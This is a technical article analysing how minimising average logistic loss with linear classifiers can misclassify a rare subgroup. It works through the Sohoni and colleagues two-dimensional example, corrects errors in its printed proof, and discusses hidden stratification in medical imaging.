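# Why minimising average loss can misclassify a rare subgroup: an analysis with linear models

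## Average loss, subgroups and linear classifiers

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an example. For instance, it might label a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". In machine learning, a developer builds a classifier from labelled data. The developer picks a family of candidate rules and a loss function, which gives each prediction a number that is small when the prediction fits the true label and large when it does not. Training is the search for the candidate with the lowest average loss over all the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and most classifiers in use are trained with some version of it.

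A classifier can have a low average loss and still do very badly on particular kinds of example. Suppose a label covers two kinds, a common one (the dominant subgroup) and an uncommon one (the rare subgroup). The classifier with the lowest average loss can be right on nearly all of the dominant subgroup and wrong on most of the rare one, even when another classifier in the same family would have done well on both. Linear classifiers, which divide the space of examples with a flat boundary, are simple enough that we can work out by hand how this happens.

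### Linear classifiers and the logistic loss

*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) calls the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk. The population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. We would like to minimise the population risk, but it depends on an unknown distribution, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the empirical risk instead. With many examples and few features the two risks are nearly equal, so an argument about rare subgroups can start from the population risk. A failure that appears there is not caused by sampling error, so collecting more data in the same proportions will not fix it.

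A linear classifier describes each example by a list of numbers, the feature vector x, and has a weight vector w of the same length. It predicts the label +1 when the product w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where w·x = 0, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If two points lie on the boundary, their difference d satisfies w·d = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary and is called its normal. The boundary turns when w turns but stays in place when w only gets longer. The general form adds a constant to w·x so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022, first released in 2020) leave out the constant in *No Subclass Left Behind*, noting that this only simplifies the analysis.

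An example's score is w·x multiplied by its true label y, which is +1 or −1. A positive score means a correct prediction. When w has length 1, the absolute value of the score is the example's distance from the boundary.

Accuracy itself makes a poor target for training. It only counts right and wrong answers, so it stays flat under most small changes to w, and multiplying w by a positive constant does not move it at all. Logistic regression uses a smooth substitute. It turns w·x into a probability that the label is +1 by means of the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and takes as its loss minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. Written in terms of the score, this is

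loss = log(1 + exp(−score)), with slope −σ(−score).

| Score | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | −0.993 |
| −2 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

On the correct side of the boundary, the loss keeps falling but flattens out, so raising the score of a confident, correct example barely reduces it further. On the wrong side, the loss approaches a straight line, and its slope never gets steeper than −1. This limits how much a rare subgroup can influence training. The training procedure changes w using the negative gradient of the average loss, which is the sum of every example's features times its label, each weighted by σ(−score) and divided by the number of examples. If 1% of examples belong to the rare subgroup and all of them are badly misclassified, their combined weight is still at most 0.01. If the other 99% are correctly classified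 with a score of 2, their combined weight is about 0.118, nearly twelve times as much.

The balance changes if the dominant examples can reach much higher scores, and scores grow with the length of w. Without regularisation, logistic regression may put no limit on that length. If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling it doubles every score and lowers every loss, so there is no best w. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the optimiser then drives the weights towards infinity.

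L2 regularisation removes the problem. It can either add a penalty, λ times the squared length of w, to the average loss, or leave the loss unchanged and require the length of w to be at most R. For the logistic loss, the two versions lead to the same solutions, because the bounded problem is convex and w = 0 lies strictly inside the permitted region, so a standard duality theorem applies. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) makes this argument for logistic regression and adds that the matching λ depends on the data as well as on R. A small R corresponds to a large λ, and both mean strong regularisation. Sohoni and colleagues use the bound, which is convenient because once the best w reaches length R, only its direction remains to be chosen, and the direction alone determines which examples the classifier gets right.

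### What an average hides

A classifier's accuracy on a subgroup is the share of that subgroup's examples that it labels correctly. Its worst-subgroup accuracy is the lowest of these figures. Overall accuracy is the average of the subgroup accuracies weighted by size, and the weighting can bury a disaster. Take a classifier with 99.8% accuracy on 99% of the examples and 8% accuracy on the remaining 1%:

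0.99 × 99.8% + 0.01 × 8% = 98.80% + 0.08% ≈ 98.9%.

On a test set of 10,000 examples, this classifier makes about 112 mistakes, 92 of them on the 100 rare examples. Yet correcting all 92 would raise overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The average loss has the same structure. If α is the rare fraction, the share of each label's examples that belongs to its rare subgroup, and the two labels mirror each other, then ERM minimises

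(1 − α) × (average loss on the dominant subgroup) + α × (average loss on the rare subgroup).

As α shrinks, so does the price of doing badly on the rare subgroup.

Anyone who knows the subgroups can report accuracy for each one, but often nobody knows them, because a single label covers several kinds of example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this hidden stratification, and its chest-drain case has become the standard illustration. The label was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The classifier was a reproduction of a well-known published model, built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through its errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual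 treatment, so a visible drain is good evidence that a doctor has already found the pneumothorax.

The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not, and 80% had a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure matched the published one and did not reveal the weaker performance on cases without a drain. These were also the cases that mattered clinically, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

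More recent medical classifiers have the same problem. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used clustering to look for unlabelled subgroups. On chest X-rays, they found clusters with under 60% accuracy, while most clusters reached around 90%. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. On skin lesions, one cluster of 738 images had an accuracy of 5%. It held 721 benign lesions and only 17 malignant ones, so it consisted almost entirely of false alarms. These figures need some care because the clustering used the classifier's own predictions as one of its inputs, which helps it group errors together.

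### Inherent hardness and imbalance

A subgroup's size alone explains little about why a classifier does poorly on it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a classifier trained on X-rays of bones and joints labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images showing metal hardware (11% of the cases) and 0.76 on those showing degenerative joint disease (43%). Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, whereas degenerative disease is subtle and the training labels often missed it.

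Sohoni and colleagues separate two causes of poor performance on a subgroup. Some subgroups are *inherently hard* because they look so much like examples of the other label that no model in the chosen family does well on them. The inherent hardness of a task is the lowest worst-subgroup error that any model in the family can reach, regardless of the amount of data or the training method. Only a richer family of models or more informative features can reduce it. The other cause is *imbalance*, where the family contains a model that does well on every subgroup, but ERM chooses a different model because its average loss is lower.

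Telling the two apart in practice requires more than knowing the subgroup's share of the data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (2025) cites several studies in which raising a subgroup's share of the training set had little or no effect on its accuracy. We would expect this result if the subgroup were inherently hard, but also if the model already handled it as well as it could. A better test is to find a model that does well on the subgroup where ERM did badly.

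Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, come close to such a test for chest drains. They used ERM to train a standard image network on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the healthy cases had none. The AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and diagnosis agreed, but 0.23 on those where they disagreed (a pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without a pneumothorax). Without changing the network, they then rescaled its outputs separately for images with and without drains, so that a drain no longer counted as evidence of disease. This raised the AUC on the disagreeing images to 0.73. The network had therefore learned to detect real signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had outweighed them in its original outputs.

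This is not a clean demonstration. The rescaling requires information about whether each new patient has a drain, which the original classifier did not have, and the AUC on the agreeing images fell to 0.73 as well. The test sets were also small, with 100 images in all. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that drain-free cases are simply too difficult.

Medical data rarely isolates one cause of a subgroup's errors. In the original chest-drain case, the images with drains were more numerous, easier to recognise and more reliably labelled. With linear models, we can place the subgroups so that a good boundary clearly exists, which rules out hardness as the cause, and then work out why ERM produces a different one.

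### Chance, and worse than chance

When two labels are equally common, a classifier that guesses by coin toss and one that always predicts the same label are both right half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%. The coin toss achieves this accuracy on every subgroup, whatever its size.

ERM's accuracy on a rare subgroup can drop to chance. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) froze eight large pretrained image models and trained a single linear layer on the features of each with the logistic loss. The best of these classifiers detected 96.7% of small pneumothoraces when a chest tube was visible. Without a tube, none of the eight did better than random guessing. Training the whole network raised detection of the tube-free cases to 72% for one model, so some of the failure may occur because these cases are hard for a linear layer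 on fixed features, rather than because of imbalance.

Accuracy on a subgroup can also fall far below chance. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an ERM classifier, tested on census data after a shift in the mix of education levels, with 55% accuracy overall and 8% on its worst group, where random guessing would give 50%. In the same experiment, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest subgroup loss instead of the average, reached 56%.

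Inherent hardness alone cannot explain an accuracy as low as 8%. Sohoni and colleagues define it over models that may randomise, including one that guesses by coin toss, so a worst-subgroup accuracy of at least 50% is always attainable. Any lower accuracy results from which of the available models training produced.

Whether a linear classifier's accuracy on the rare subgroup falls to chance or towards zero depends on where the subgroup's centre lies relative to the decision boundary. If the centre lies on the boundary, symmetric noise puts half of the subgroup's examples on each side, and accuracy is at chance. If the centre lies on the wrong side, the classifier gets most of the subgroup wrong, and the less the examples scatter around their centre, the closer accuracy comes to zero. In the two-dimensional example that Sohoni and colleagues constructed, the centre lies on the wrong side,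 and ERM's accuracy on the rare subgroup approaches zero as the rare fraction shrinks.

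## A two-dimensional example in which ERM misclassifies the rare subgroup

The example that Sohoni and colleagues constructed starts from two hidden attributes, Z₁ and Z₂, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is simply Z₂. The classifier sees neither attribute directly. It sees two features computed from them:

x₁ = 4Z₁ + noise

x₂ = Z₁ + 3Z₂ + noise

The noise is normal with standard deviation s and is drawn separately for each feature. The two attributes agree in a fraction 1 − α of the examples and disagree in the remaining fraction α. Each label therefore has a dominant subgroup, where Z₁ equals the label, and a rare one, where Z₁ is its opposite.

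| Label | Subgroup | Z₁ | Centre (x₁, x₂) | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | dominant | +1 | (4, 4) | (1 − α)/2 |
| +1 | rare | −1 | (−4, 2) | α/2 |
| −1 | dominant | −1 | (−4, −4) | (1 − α)/2 |
| −1 | rare | +1 | (4, −2) | α/2 |

The labels are balanced, and the only imbalance is between subgroups within the same label. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) lists this arrangement among the kinds of imbalance that its model of training is meant to cover.

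In a plot of the example, a large cloud of plus signs lies in the upper right, around (4, 4), and a large cloud of minus signs lies in the lower left, around (−4, −4). A few plus signs lie on the left, a little above the horizontal axis, around (−4, 2), and a few minus signs lie on the right, a little below it, around (4, −2). Sohoni and colleagues set the noise level s equal to α, the rare subgroup's share of each label. The clouds are therefore very tight when the subgroup is rare. If it makes up 1% of a label, each cloud has a spread of 0.01, while the clouds lie several units apart. Using one number for both quantities shortens the formulas, but it also means that shrinking α makes the subgroup rarer and the clouds tighter at the same time.

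The horizontal feature x₁ is spurious. Its sign agrees with the label throughout the dominant subgroup and disagrees throughout the rare one.

Because the two labels mirror each other, multiplying each cloud's centre by its label gives only two distinct points, a = (4, 4) for the dominant subgroup and b = (−4, 2) for the rare one. These are the label-signed means. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) multiplies features by labels in the same way. A line through the origin with normal w classifies the dominant centres correctly exactly when w·a > 0, and the rare centres correctly exactly when w·b > 0.

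### A line that is right on all four groups

The horizontal axis is one such line, since both plus clouds lie above it and both minus clouds lie below it. Its normal is (0, 1), which gives the dominant subgroup a score of 4 and the rare subgroup a score of 2.

Many other normals w also satisfy w·a > 0 and w·b > 0. These conditions simplify to w₂ > −w₁ and w₂ > 2w₁, which hold for every direction of w between 63.4° and 135°, measured anticlockwise from the x₁-axis.

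Within that range, the normal (−1, 4)/√17 makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. Its boundary is the line x₂ = x₁/4, which climbs gently from left to right. The two scores are equal:

dominant: (−1 × 4 + 4 × 4)/√17 = 12/√17 ≈ 2.91

rare: (−1 × −4 + 4 × 2)/√17 = 12/√17 ≈ 2.91

Turning the line either way raises one score and lowers the other, so no line does better on its worse subgroup. This line is the max-margin classifier for the four centres, the linear classifier whose smallest score is as large as possible for a weight vector of its length. Group DRO also selects this line in this example.

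The hidden attributes explain the odd-looking negative weight on x₁. The second feature, x₂, mixes the label with a trace of Z₁, and the first feature contains Z₁ alone. Leaving out the noise,

−x₁ + 4x₂ = −4Z₁ + 4(Z₁ + 3Z₂) = 12Z₂.

Z₁ cancels, so the score depends only on the label. The dominant and rare subgroups therefore have the same score for a given label.

Sohoni and colleagues give this normal as (−1, 4)/√5 and describe it as normalised to length 1, but its length is 1.84. The divisor should be √17. The error does not affect the boundary, which does not depend on the normal's length.

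With a spread of 0.01, a score of 2.91 puts the boundary 291 standard deviations away from every centre. The rare subgroup is therefore not inherently hard to classify in this example.

*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier example with the clouds arranged differently. The rare clouds are at the lower left and upper right, and the good boundary is a horizontal line. ERM instead chooses a diagonal line, which fails in the same way.

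### The direction that ERM chooses

Suppose for the moment that every example sits exactly at its subgroup's centre. Writing ℓ(t) for the logistic loss at a score t, ERM minimises

(1 − α) · ℓ(w·a) + α · ℓ(w·b)

over all w of length at most R. The best w always has length exactly R. Some line is right on everything, so the loss has no minimum at any finite w, and because it is convex, its lowest point within the bound has to lie on the edge. Only the direction is left to choose. (The bound matters a great deal, since without it ERM would end up somewhere else.)

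As α goes to 0, the second term vanishes, because ℓ(w·b) cannot exceed a fixed value while the length of w is at most R. What remains is ℓ(w·a), which falls as w·a rises. Among all vectors of a given length, the one with the largest product with a is the one that points the same way as a. The normal therefore turns towards (1, 1)/√2, at 45°, and the scores become:

dominant: (4 + 4)/√2 = 4√2 ≈ 5.66

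rare: (−4 + 2)/√2 = −√2 ≈ −1.41

The boundary is now the line x₂ = −x₁. At x₁ = −4 the line is at x₂ = 4, so the small plus cloud at (−4, 2) lies below it, on the minus side. The small minus cloud at (4, −2) lies above it, on the plus side. The line misclassifies both rare groups, and both dominant groups are further from it than they would be from any other boundary line.

Here too the hidden attributes make the result easier to understand. Leaving out the noise,

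x₁ + x₂ = 4Z₁ + Z₁ + 3Z₂ = 5Z₁ + 3Z₂.

This sum always has the same sign as Z₁, so in the limit ERM produces a classifier that detects Z₁ instead of the label. Its overall accuracy is 1 − α, the fraction of cases in which the two attributes agree.

ERM uses x₁ even though x₂ already separates the labels, because using both features raises the dominant subgroup's score. The length of w is fixed, so the squares of its weights must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on either feature gives a dominant score of 4. Splitting it equally gives each feature a weight of 0.707, and because these sum to more than 1, the score rises by 41% to 5.66. The gain is this large because x₁ is exactly as useful as x₂ for the dominant subgroup.

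### Why a higher score on a correct example still lowers the loss

With the normal vector (−1, 4)/√17, the classifier already labels every dominant example correctly, with a score of 2.91. Raising that score to 5.66 corrects no mistakes but still lowers the loss, because the logistic loss always decreases as the score increases.

Switching from the good line, which classifies every example correctly, to the 45° line lowers the loss on each dominant example only slightly. At R = 1, the score rises from 2.91 to 5.66 and the loss falls from 0.0530 to 0.0035, a difference of about 0.05. On a rare example, the score falls from 2.91 to −1.41 and the loss rises from 0.053 to 1.632, a change about 32 times as large. But among 1,000 examples of one label at α = 0.001, 999 are dominant and one is rare, so the switch lowers the total loss on the dominant examples by about 49.5 and raises the loss on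 the rare one by about 1.6. The average loss therefore falls from about 0.053 to about 0.005, even though the 45° line misclassifies the whole rare subgroup.

That comparison involves only two lines, but ERM can choose any line. The table below compares them with three others at the same R and α. Its second row gives the true minimum, found by solving numerically for the best angle.

| Normal | Tilt away from (1, 1)/√2 | Dominant score | Rare score | Average loss |
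|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0° | 5.66 | −1.41 | 0.0051 |
| ERM's choice at α = 0.001 | 8.3° | 5.60 | −0.78 | 0.0049 |
| (1, 2)/√5 | 18.4° | 5.37 | 0 | 0.0053 |
| (0, 1) | 45° | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.0183 |
| (−1, 4)/√17 | 59.0° | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0.0530 |

Most of the tenfold gap arises because the good line has to turn far enough to give the rare subgroup an equal score. The vector (1, 2)/√5 only brings the rare centre to the boundary, and its loss is 0.0053, hardly more than the minimum. But the true minimiser gives the rare centre a score of −0.78, and because the spread around that centre is only 0.001, it misclassifies practically every rare example.

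The second row also qualifies the statement in *Addressing Hidden Stratification* that the ERM classifier "pays little attention to the rare subclasses". That is fair in the limit, but at α = 0.001 the rare subgroup is a thousandth of the data and yet accounts for 32% of the average loss along the 45° line, and it rotates the boundary by more than eight degrees. ERM does respond to the rare examples, but too weakly to classify them correctly.

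If the boundary turns because the loss rewards extra score, then a loss without that reward should leave it in the right place. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed such losses in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One of them follows the logistic loss up to a chosen score u and then rises as its mirror image, so the loss is lowest at u. With u = 2.9 and R = 1, a vector w of length just under 1 in the direction (−1, 4) gives both subgroups a score of exactly 2.9, so every example has the lowest possible loss. No other w does this, because requiring a score of 2.9 for each subgroup gives two equations, which determine the two weights. If we ignore the noise, the result is the same for every positive α, so the rarity of the subgroup no longer affects the boundary.

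Puli and colleagues also trained image classifiers with four losses that discourage large scores. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, worst-subgroup accuracy was 70.8% with ERM and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the other four losses. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the algebra, because the classifiers were neural networks, each figure is the mean of two training runs, and they chose settings using subgroup labels for a validation set.

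*Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) gives an independently constructed example with the same order of events during training. It places a majority of points at (1, 0) and a minority at (−1/2, 3γ), where γ is a small positive number and all the points have the same label after folding. As in the example of Sohoni and colleagues, some w classifies every point correctly, but the majority's direction gives the minority a negative score, here −1/2. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from w = 0, first moves almost straight along the majority's direction. The path starts to bend towards a w that classifies both groups correctly only once the majority's scores are large and its slopes therefore small.

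Shamir proved that, with a minority fraction ε and a step size of at most 1, gradient descent needs at least 19/(480γ²ε) steps before the minority's score turns positive. For γ = 1/8 and ε = 0.001, this bound is more than 2,500 steps, and halving ε doubles it. Shamir put no bound on the length of w, so in that setting the minority is eventually classified correctly. A fixed bound R stops w from growing indefinitely, so the dominant subgroup's slopes never become small enough for a sufficiently rare subgroup to be classified correctly.

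### Checking the printed proof

Real point clouds have some spread, so a proof of the limiting direction must allow for noise. Sohoni and colleagues' proof has a sound outline but one faulty step.

They begin by replacing each cloud with its centre. The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than −1, so moving an example changes its loss by no more than it changes its score. Averaged over a cloud, the error from this replacement is at most s√(2/π) times the length of w. (An intermediate line uses |w₁| + |w₂| in place of the length, which can be larger by a factor of √2. The final bound is still correct, because the noise in w·x has standard deviation exactly s times the length of w.) With s = α, the average loss is therefore

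(1 − α) · ℓ(w·a) + α · ℓ(w·b), give or take α√(2/π)R.

For a fixed R, every term except the first is at most of order α, and the first term is smallest at (1, 1)/√2.

The next step is to show that ERM's direction cannot be far from (1, 1)/√2. The first term of the loss has a smooth minimum at that direction, so a small tilt of δ radians raises it roughly in proportion to δ². The tilt changes the dominant score to 4√2 · cos δ, which is roughly 4√2 · (1 − δ²/2), and at R = 1 the dominant loss rises by about 0.0098 · δ². Sohoni and colleagues instead state that turning the normal by an angle of order α raises the first term by an amount of order α. If that were so, a larger turn would raise the first term by more than the remaining terms could fall, and the tilt would have to be of order α. But a tilt of 0.001 radians raises the dominant loss by about 0.00000001, far less than the 0.001 or so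 that their statement suggests.

With this correction, the bounding argument gives a weaker result. A rise of order δ² must be offset by terms of order α, so δ can be at most of order √α. This still goes to 0 as α does, so the limiting direction is still (1, 1)/√2, but for a given α the bound is considerably looser. At R = 1 and α = 0.001, even with the noise ignored, this kind of bound allows a tilt of about 21°, and a tilt of 18.4° is enough to bring the rare centre to the boundary. The bound alone therefore does not show that ERM misclassifies the rare subgroup.

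A better method is to compare slopes instead of total losses. Start from (1, 1)/√2 and turn the normal by δ towards the rare subgroup. The rare score is then −√2 · cos δ + 3√2 · sin δ. At the minimum, the rate at which turning further raises the dominant loss must equal the rate at which it lowers the rare loss:

(1 − α) · σ(−R × dominant score) · 4√2 · sin δ = α · σ(−R × rare score) · (3√2 · cos δ + √2 · sin δ).

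The left side starts at zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The right side is α times a number that stays bounded. The two can only balance if δ is of order α, which is the rate that Sohoni and colleagues stated. For very small α the solution is

δ ≈ (3/4) · α · σ(√2R)/σ(−4√2R).

This still holds with noise. Each cloud is round, so the spread in its scores is the same whichever way w points, and the average dominant loss still depends on direction only through w·a. Its minimum therefore stays at exactly 45°, where its slope is zero. The noise slightly changes the two σ factors, but this change disappears as α shrinks.

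The proof also contains a few smaller errors that don't affect the result. It gives the variance of the rare subgroup's score as α times the squared length of w, but the set-up implies a factor of α². The true spread is therefore smaller than the printed one, which only helps the next claim, that ERM's accuracy on the rare subgroup is at most of order α. The formula for the loss on the negative label has a wrong sign, but the argument uses only the positive label. One copy of the proof gives the limit of the weights as (1, 1)/√2, while another gives it more exactly as a multiple of that vector, since the weights have length R. One conference reviewer of the paper by Sohoni and colleagues had not gone through the proofs in detail, and another complained of typos.

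For small α, the tilt is roughly proportional to α, with a factor of about 173 at R = 1. The factor is this large because the model classifies the dominant examples correctly with such confidence that a small turn barely raises their loss. A rare fraction of 0.0001 tilts the normal by 1.0°. At 0.001, the approximation gives 9.9° and the exact solution is 8.3°, nearly half of the 18.4° at which the rare centre would reach the boundary.

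## How accuracy on the rare subgroup changes as it becomes rarer

The tilt of ERM's boundary determines the rare subgroup's average score, but its accuracy also depends on how widely individual scores scatter around that average. Suppose w has length 1, the rare subgroup's label-signed mean is b, and the noise is normal with standard deviation s in every direction. The scores are then normal with mean w·b and standard deviation s. The classifier is right when the score is positive, so

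rare accuracy = Φ(w·b/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A rare centre one standard deviation to the correct side of the boundary gives an accuracy of 84%, and one to the wrong side gives 16%. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, use the same formula with s = 1 to measure worst-subgroup error.

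### The limit and its three cases

Let a be the dominant subgroup's label-signed mean, with length ‖a‖, and hold s and R fixed while α goes to 0. At α = 0, only the dominant subgroup contributes to the loss. Its noise is the same in every direction, so the best direction is a/‖a‖, as in the two-dimensional example.

This holds whatever the length of w. With noise, a few dominant examples fall on the wrong side of any boundary, and a longer w increases their losses. The best length is therefore finite even without regularisation. It is 2‖a‖/s², or R if R is smaller.

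A small positive α changes the average loss only slightly, and the loss at α = 0 has a single minimum, so ERM's choice must approach that minimum as α shrinks. Putting a/‖a‖ in place of w gives the limit:

rare accuracy → Φ(a·b/(‖a‖s)).

The limit does not depend on R, though R affects how small α must be before accuracy comes close to it. The sign of a·b determines whether the limit is above or below chance.

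| a·b | Angle between a and b | Limit of rare accuracy | Limit when the noise is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | more than 90° | below 50% | near 0 |
| zero | 90° | exactly 50% | exactly 50% |
| positive | less than 90° | above 50% | near 100% |

In the example of Sohoni and colleagues, a = (4, 4) and b = (−4, 2), so a·b = −8 and the angle between a and b is 108°. As the rare subgroup becomes rarer, accuracy on it approaches Φ(−√2/s), which is below chance at every noise level s.

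There is another way to read the sign. Split the two means into the part they share, c = (a + b)/2, and the part on which they differ, p = (a − b)/2. Then a = c + p and b = c − p, and multiplying out gives

a·b = ‖c‖² − ‖p‖².

The limit of accuracy on the rare subgroup is below chance exactly when the part that differs, p, is longer than the shared part, c. That is the case here, since p = (4, 1) has length 4.12 and c = (0, 3) has length 3. Behnia and colleagues build their data from separate core and spurious features. In their model, the squared length of c minus that of p is the squared strength of the core features minus that of the spurious ones.

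*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses two features and s = 1. In one setting, meant to resemble the Waterbirds pictures, the spurious feature has strength 2 and the core feature has strength 1. The limit formula gives a rare accuracy of Φ(−3/√5), about 9%. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature would get 84% on both subgroups, which Garg and colleagues prove is the best worst-subgroup accuracy any linear classifier can reach here. If we swap the two strengths, the limit rises to 91%, so accuracy on the rare subgroup no longer collapses. ERM still does worse there than on the dominant subgroup, where it gets 98.7%, and worse than the 97.7% it would get by ignoring the spurious feature.

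### When the limit is chance

The simplest case with a·b = 0 has a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). The first feature always agrees with the label, and the second is spurious but equally strong. In the limit, the normal points along (1, 1), so the rare centre lies on the boundary and whether the classifier gets a rare example right depends only on noise.

For a small positive α, the normal turns from a towards b by some angle δ. The dominant subgroup's average score becomes √2 · cos δ and the rare subgroup's becomes √2 · sin δ. As in the earlier example, the pull of the two subgroups must balance at the minimum:

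(1 − α) · q · sin δ = α · r · cos δ.

Here q is the average of σ(−R × score) over the dominant subgroup and r is the same average over the rare one. When δ is near zero, rare scores are spread evenly around zero, so r is 1/2 and

δ ≈ α/(2q).

The slope of Φ at zero is 1/√(2π), so a rare score of about √2 · δ raises accuracy above 50% by δ/(s√π). Therefore

rare accuracy ≈ 1/2 + α/(2√π · s · q).

At R = 1 and s = 1, q is about 0.234 and the formula becomes 50% plus 1.2 times α. A rare fraction of 1% gives an accuracy of 51.2%. At 10%, where accuracy is starting to depart from this straight-line approximation, it is about 61%. A classifier that used only the first feature would get 84% on both subgroups.

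"Near chance" describes this situation accurately, but authors also use the phrase for the other kind of failure. In the introduction to *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) write that models relying on shortcuts can do no better than random guessing where the spurious correlation is "absent or opposite". A model that relies entirely on the shortcut is right half the time when the shortcut is unrelated to the label, but always wrong when the shortcut points to the wrong label.

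Their own theorem concerns the second condition. They train a small neural network with one hidden layer on data whose label depends on whether two binary inputs match. A third input agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of examples. If that fraction shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 0 on the examples where the third input and the label disagree. The network is not linear, but it fails in the same way as the linear classifier of Sohoni and colleagues.

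Accuracy on the rare subgroup can also be well above chance at a small but realistic α. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) defines a single feature's separability as the square of its mean divided by its noise level. With a separability of 5 for both features and a rare fraction of 0.1%, the paper reports 82.7% accuracy on a test set with equally sized subgroups. Accuracy on the dominant subgroup is about 99.9%, so accuracy on the rare one must be about 65%, although its limit as α approaches 0 is 50%.

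They also varied the core and spurious separabilities. Accuracy was 52.8% with a core separability of 2 and a spurious separability of 5, and 97.0% when these values were swapped. The sign of a·b predicts this order, but their accuracy formula gives about 57% and 94%, which are closer together than the printed figures. Their classifier is the linear one with the highest training accuracy, so these results show the effect of geometry but not the exact behaviour of logistic regression.

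### How to read the O(α) claim

Sohoni and colleagues state that ERM's worst-subgroup accuracy in their example is "only O(α)", meaning that, for small enough α, accuracy is at most some constant times α. This is an upper bound, and a very loose one here, so it doesn't imply that a subgroup making up 0.1% of its label would have an accuracy of roughly 0.1%.

The looseness comes from setting s equal to α. The average rare score approaches −√2, so accuracy behaves roughly like Φ(−√2/α), which falls far faster than α. At R = 1 and α = 0.001, the average rare score is −0.78, which is 780 standard deviations on the wrong side of the boundary, so the accuracy written as a decimal would start with more than 100,000 zeros.

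The printed proof does not show how the O(α) bound arises. It may come from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random variable is far from its mean. With the proof's misprinted variance of α, the inequality gives an accuracy of at most about α/2.

With s held fixed, accuracy on the rare subgroup approaches a constant above zero as the subgroup becomes rarer. The table shows this for the same four groups. The last column gives the accuracy of the line with normal (−1, 4)/√17, which treats the two subgroups equally.

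| Noise level s | ERM on the rare subgroup, limit | ERM on the dominant subgroup, limit | Equal-score line, both subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | less than 0.000001% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 8% | nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 99.8% | 93% |
| 4 | 36% | 92% | 77% |

While the rare subgroup's centre stays on the wrong side of the decision boundary, more noise raises accuracy on the subgroup because more of its examples land on the correct side by chance. With enough noise, accuracy approaches 50% from below.

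An accuracy of 45%, for example, could therefore result from a nearly right angle between a and b or from an obtuse angle with heavy noise. The dominant subgroup's accuracy helps to separate these explanations. Inverting Φ converts each accuracy back to a number of standard deviations. In the limit, dividing the rare subgroup's figure by the dominant subgroup's cancels the noise and gives a·b/‖a‖². The rare and dominant figures are −0.354 and 1.414 for s = 4, and −1.414 and 5.657 for s = 1, so the ratio is −0.25 in both cases. The sign of the ratio shows which of the three cases applies, provided that the noise is round and equal and the rare fraction is small enough for the limit to be a fair approximation.

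With a = (1, 1), b = (1, −1) and R = 1 as before, accuracy on the rare subgroup tends to 50% if the noise s stays fixed, but to Φ(3.6), or about 99.98%, if s = α. In the second case the rare score is about 3.6α, so it shrinks at the same rate as the noise and their ratio stays near 3.6. A claim about what happens as the subgroup becomes rarer should therefore include an assumption about how the noise changes.

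### The switch from failure to success

The limit doesn't show how rare the subgroup must be for ERM to misclassify it. For the 2020 example at R = 1, we can work this out by choosing an angle for the normal and solving the balance equation for the α at which ERM gives that angle. For the table, we calculate the loss without noise, then use s = 0.25 to convert the rare subgroup's scores into accuracies.

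| Rare fraction α | Angle of the normal | Dominant score | Rare score | Rare accuracy at s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50° | 5.64 | −1.04 | 0.002% |
| 0.24% | 60° | 5.46 | −0.27 | 14% |
| 0.37% | 63.4° | 5.37 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.84% | 70° | 5.13 | 0.51 | 98% |
| 3.2% | 80° | 4.63 | 1.28 | nearly 100% |
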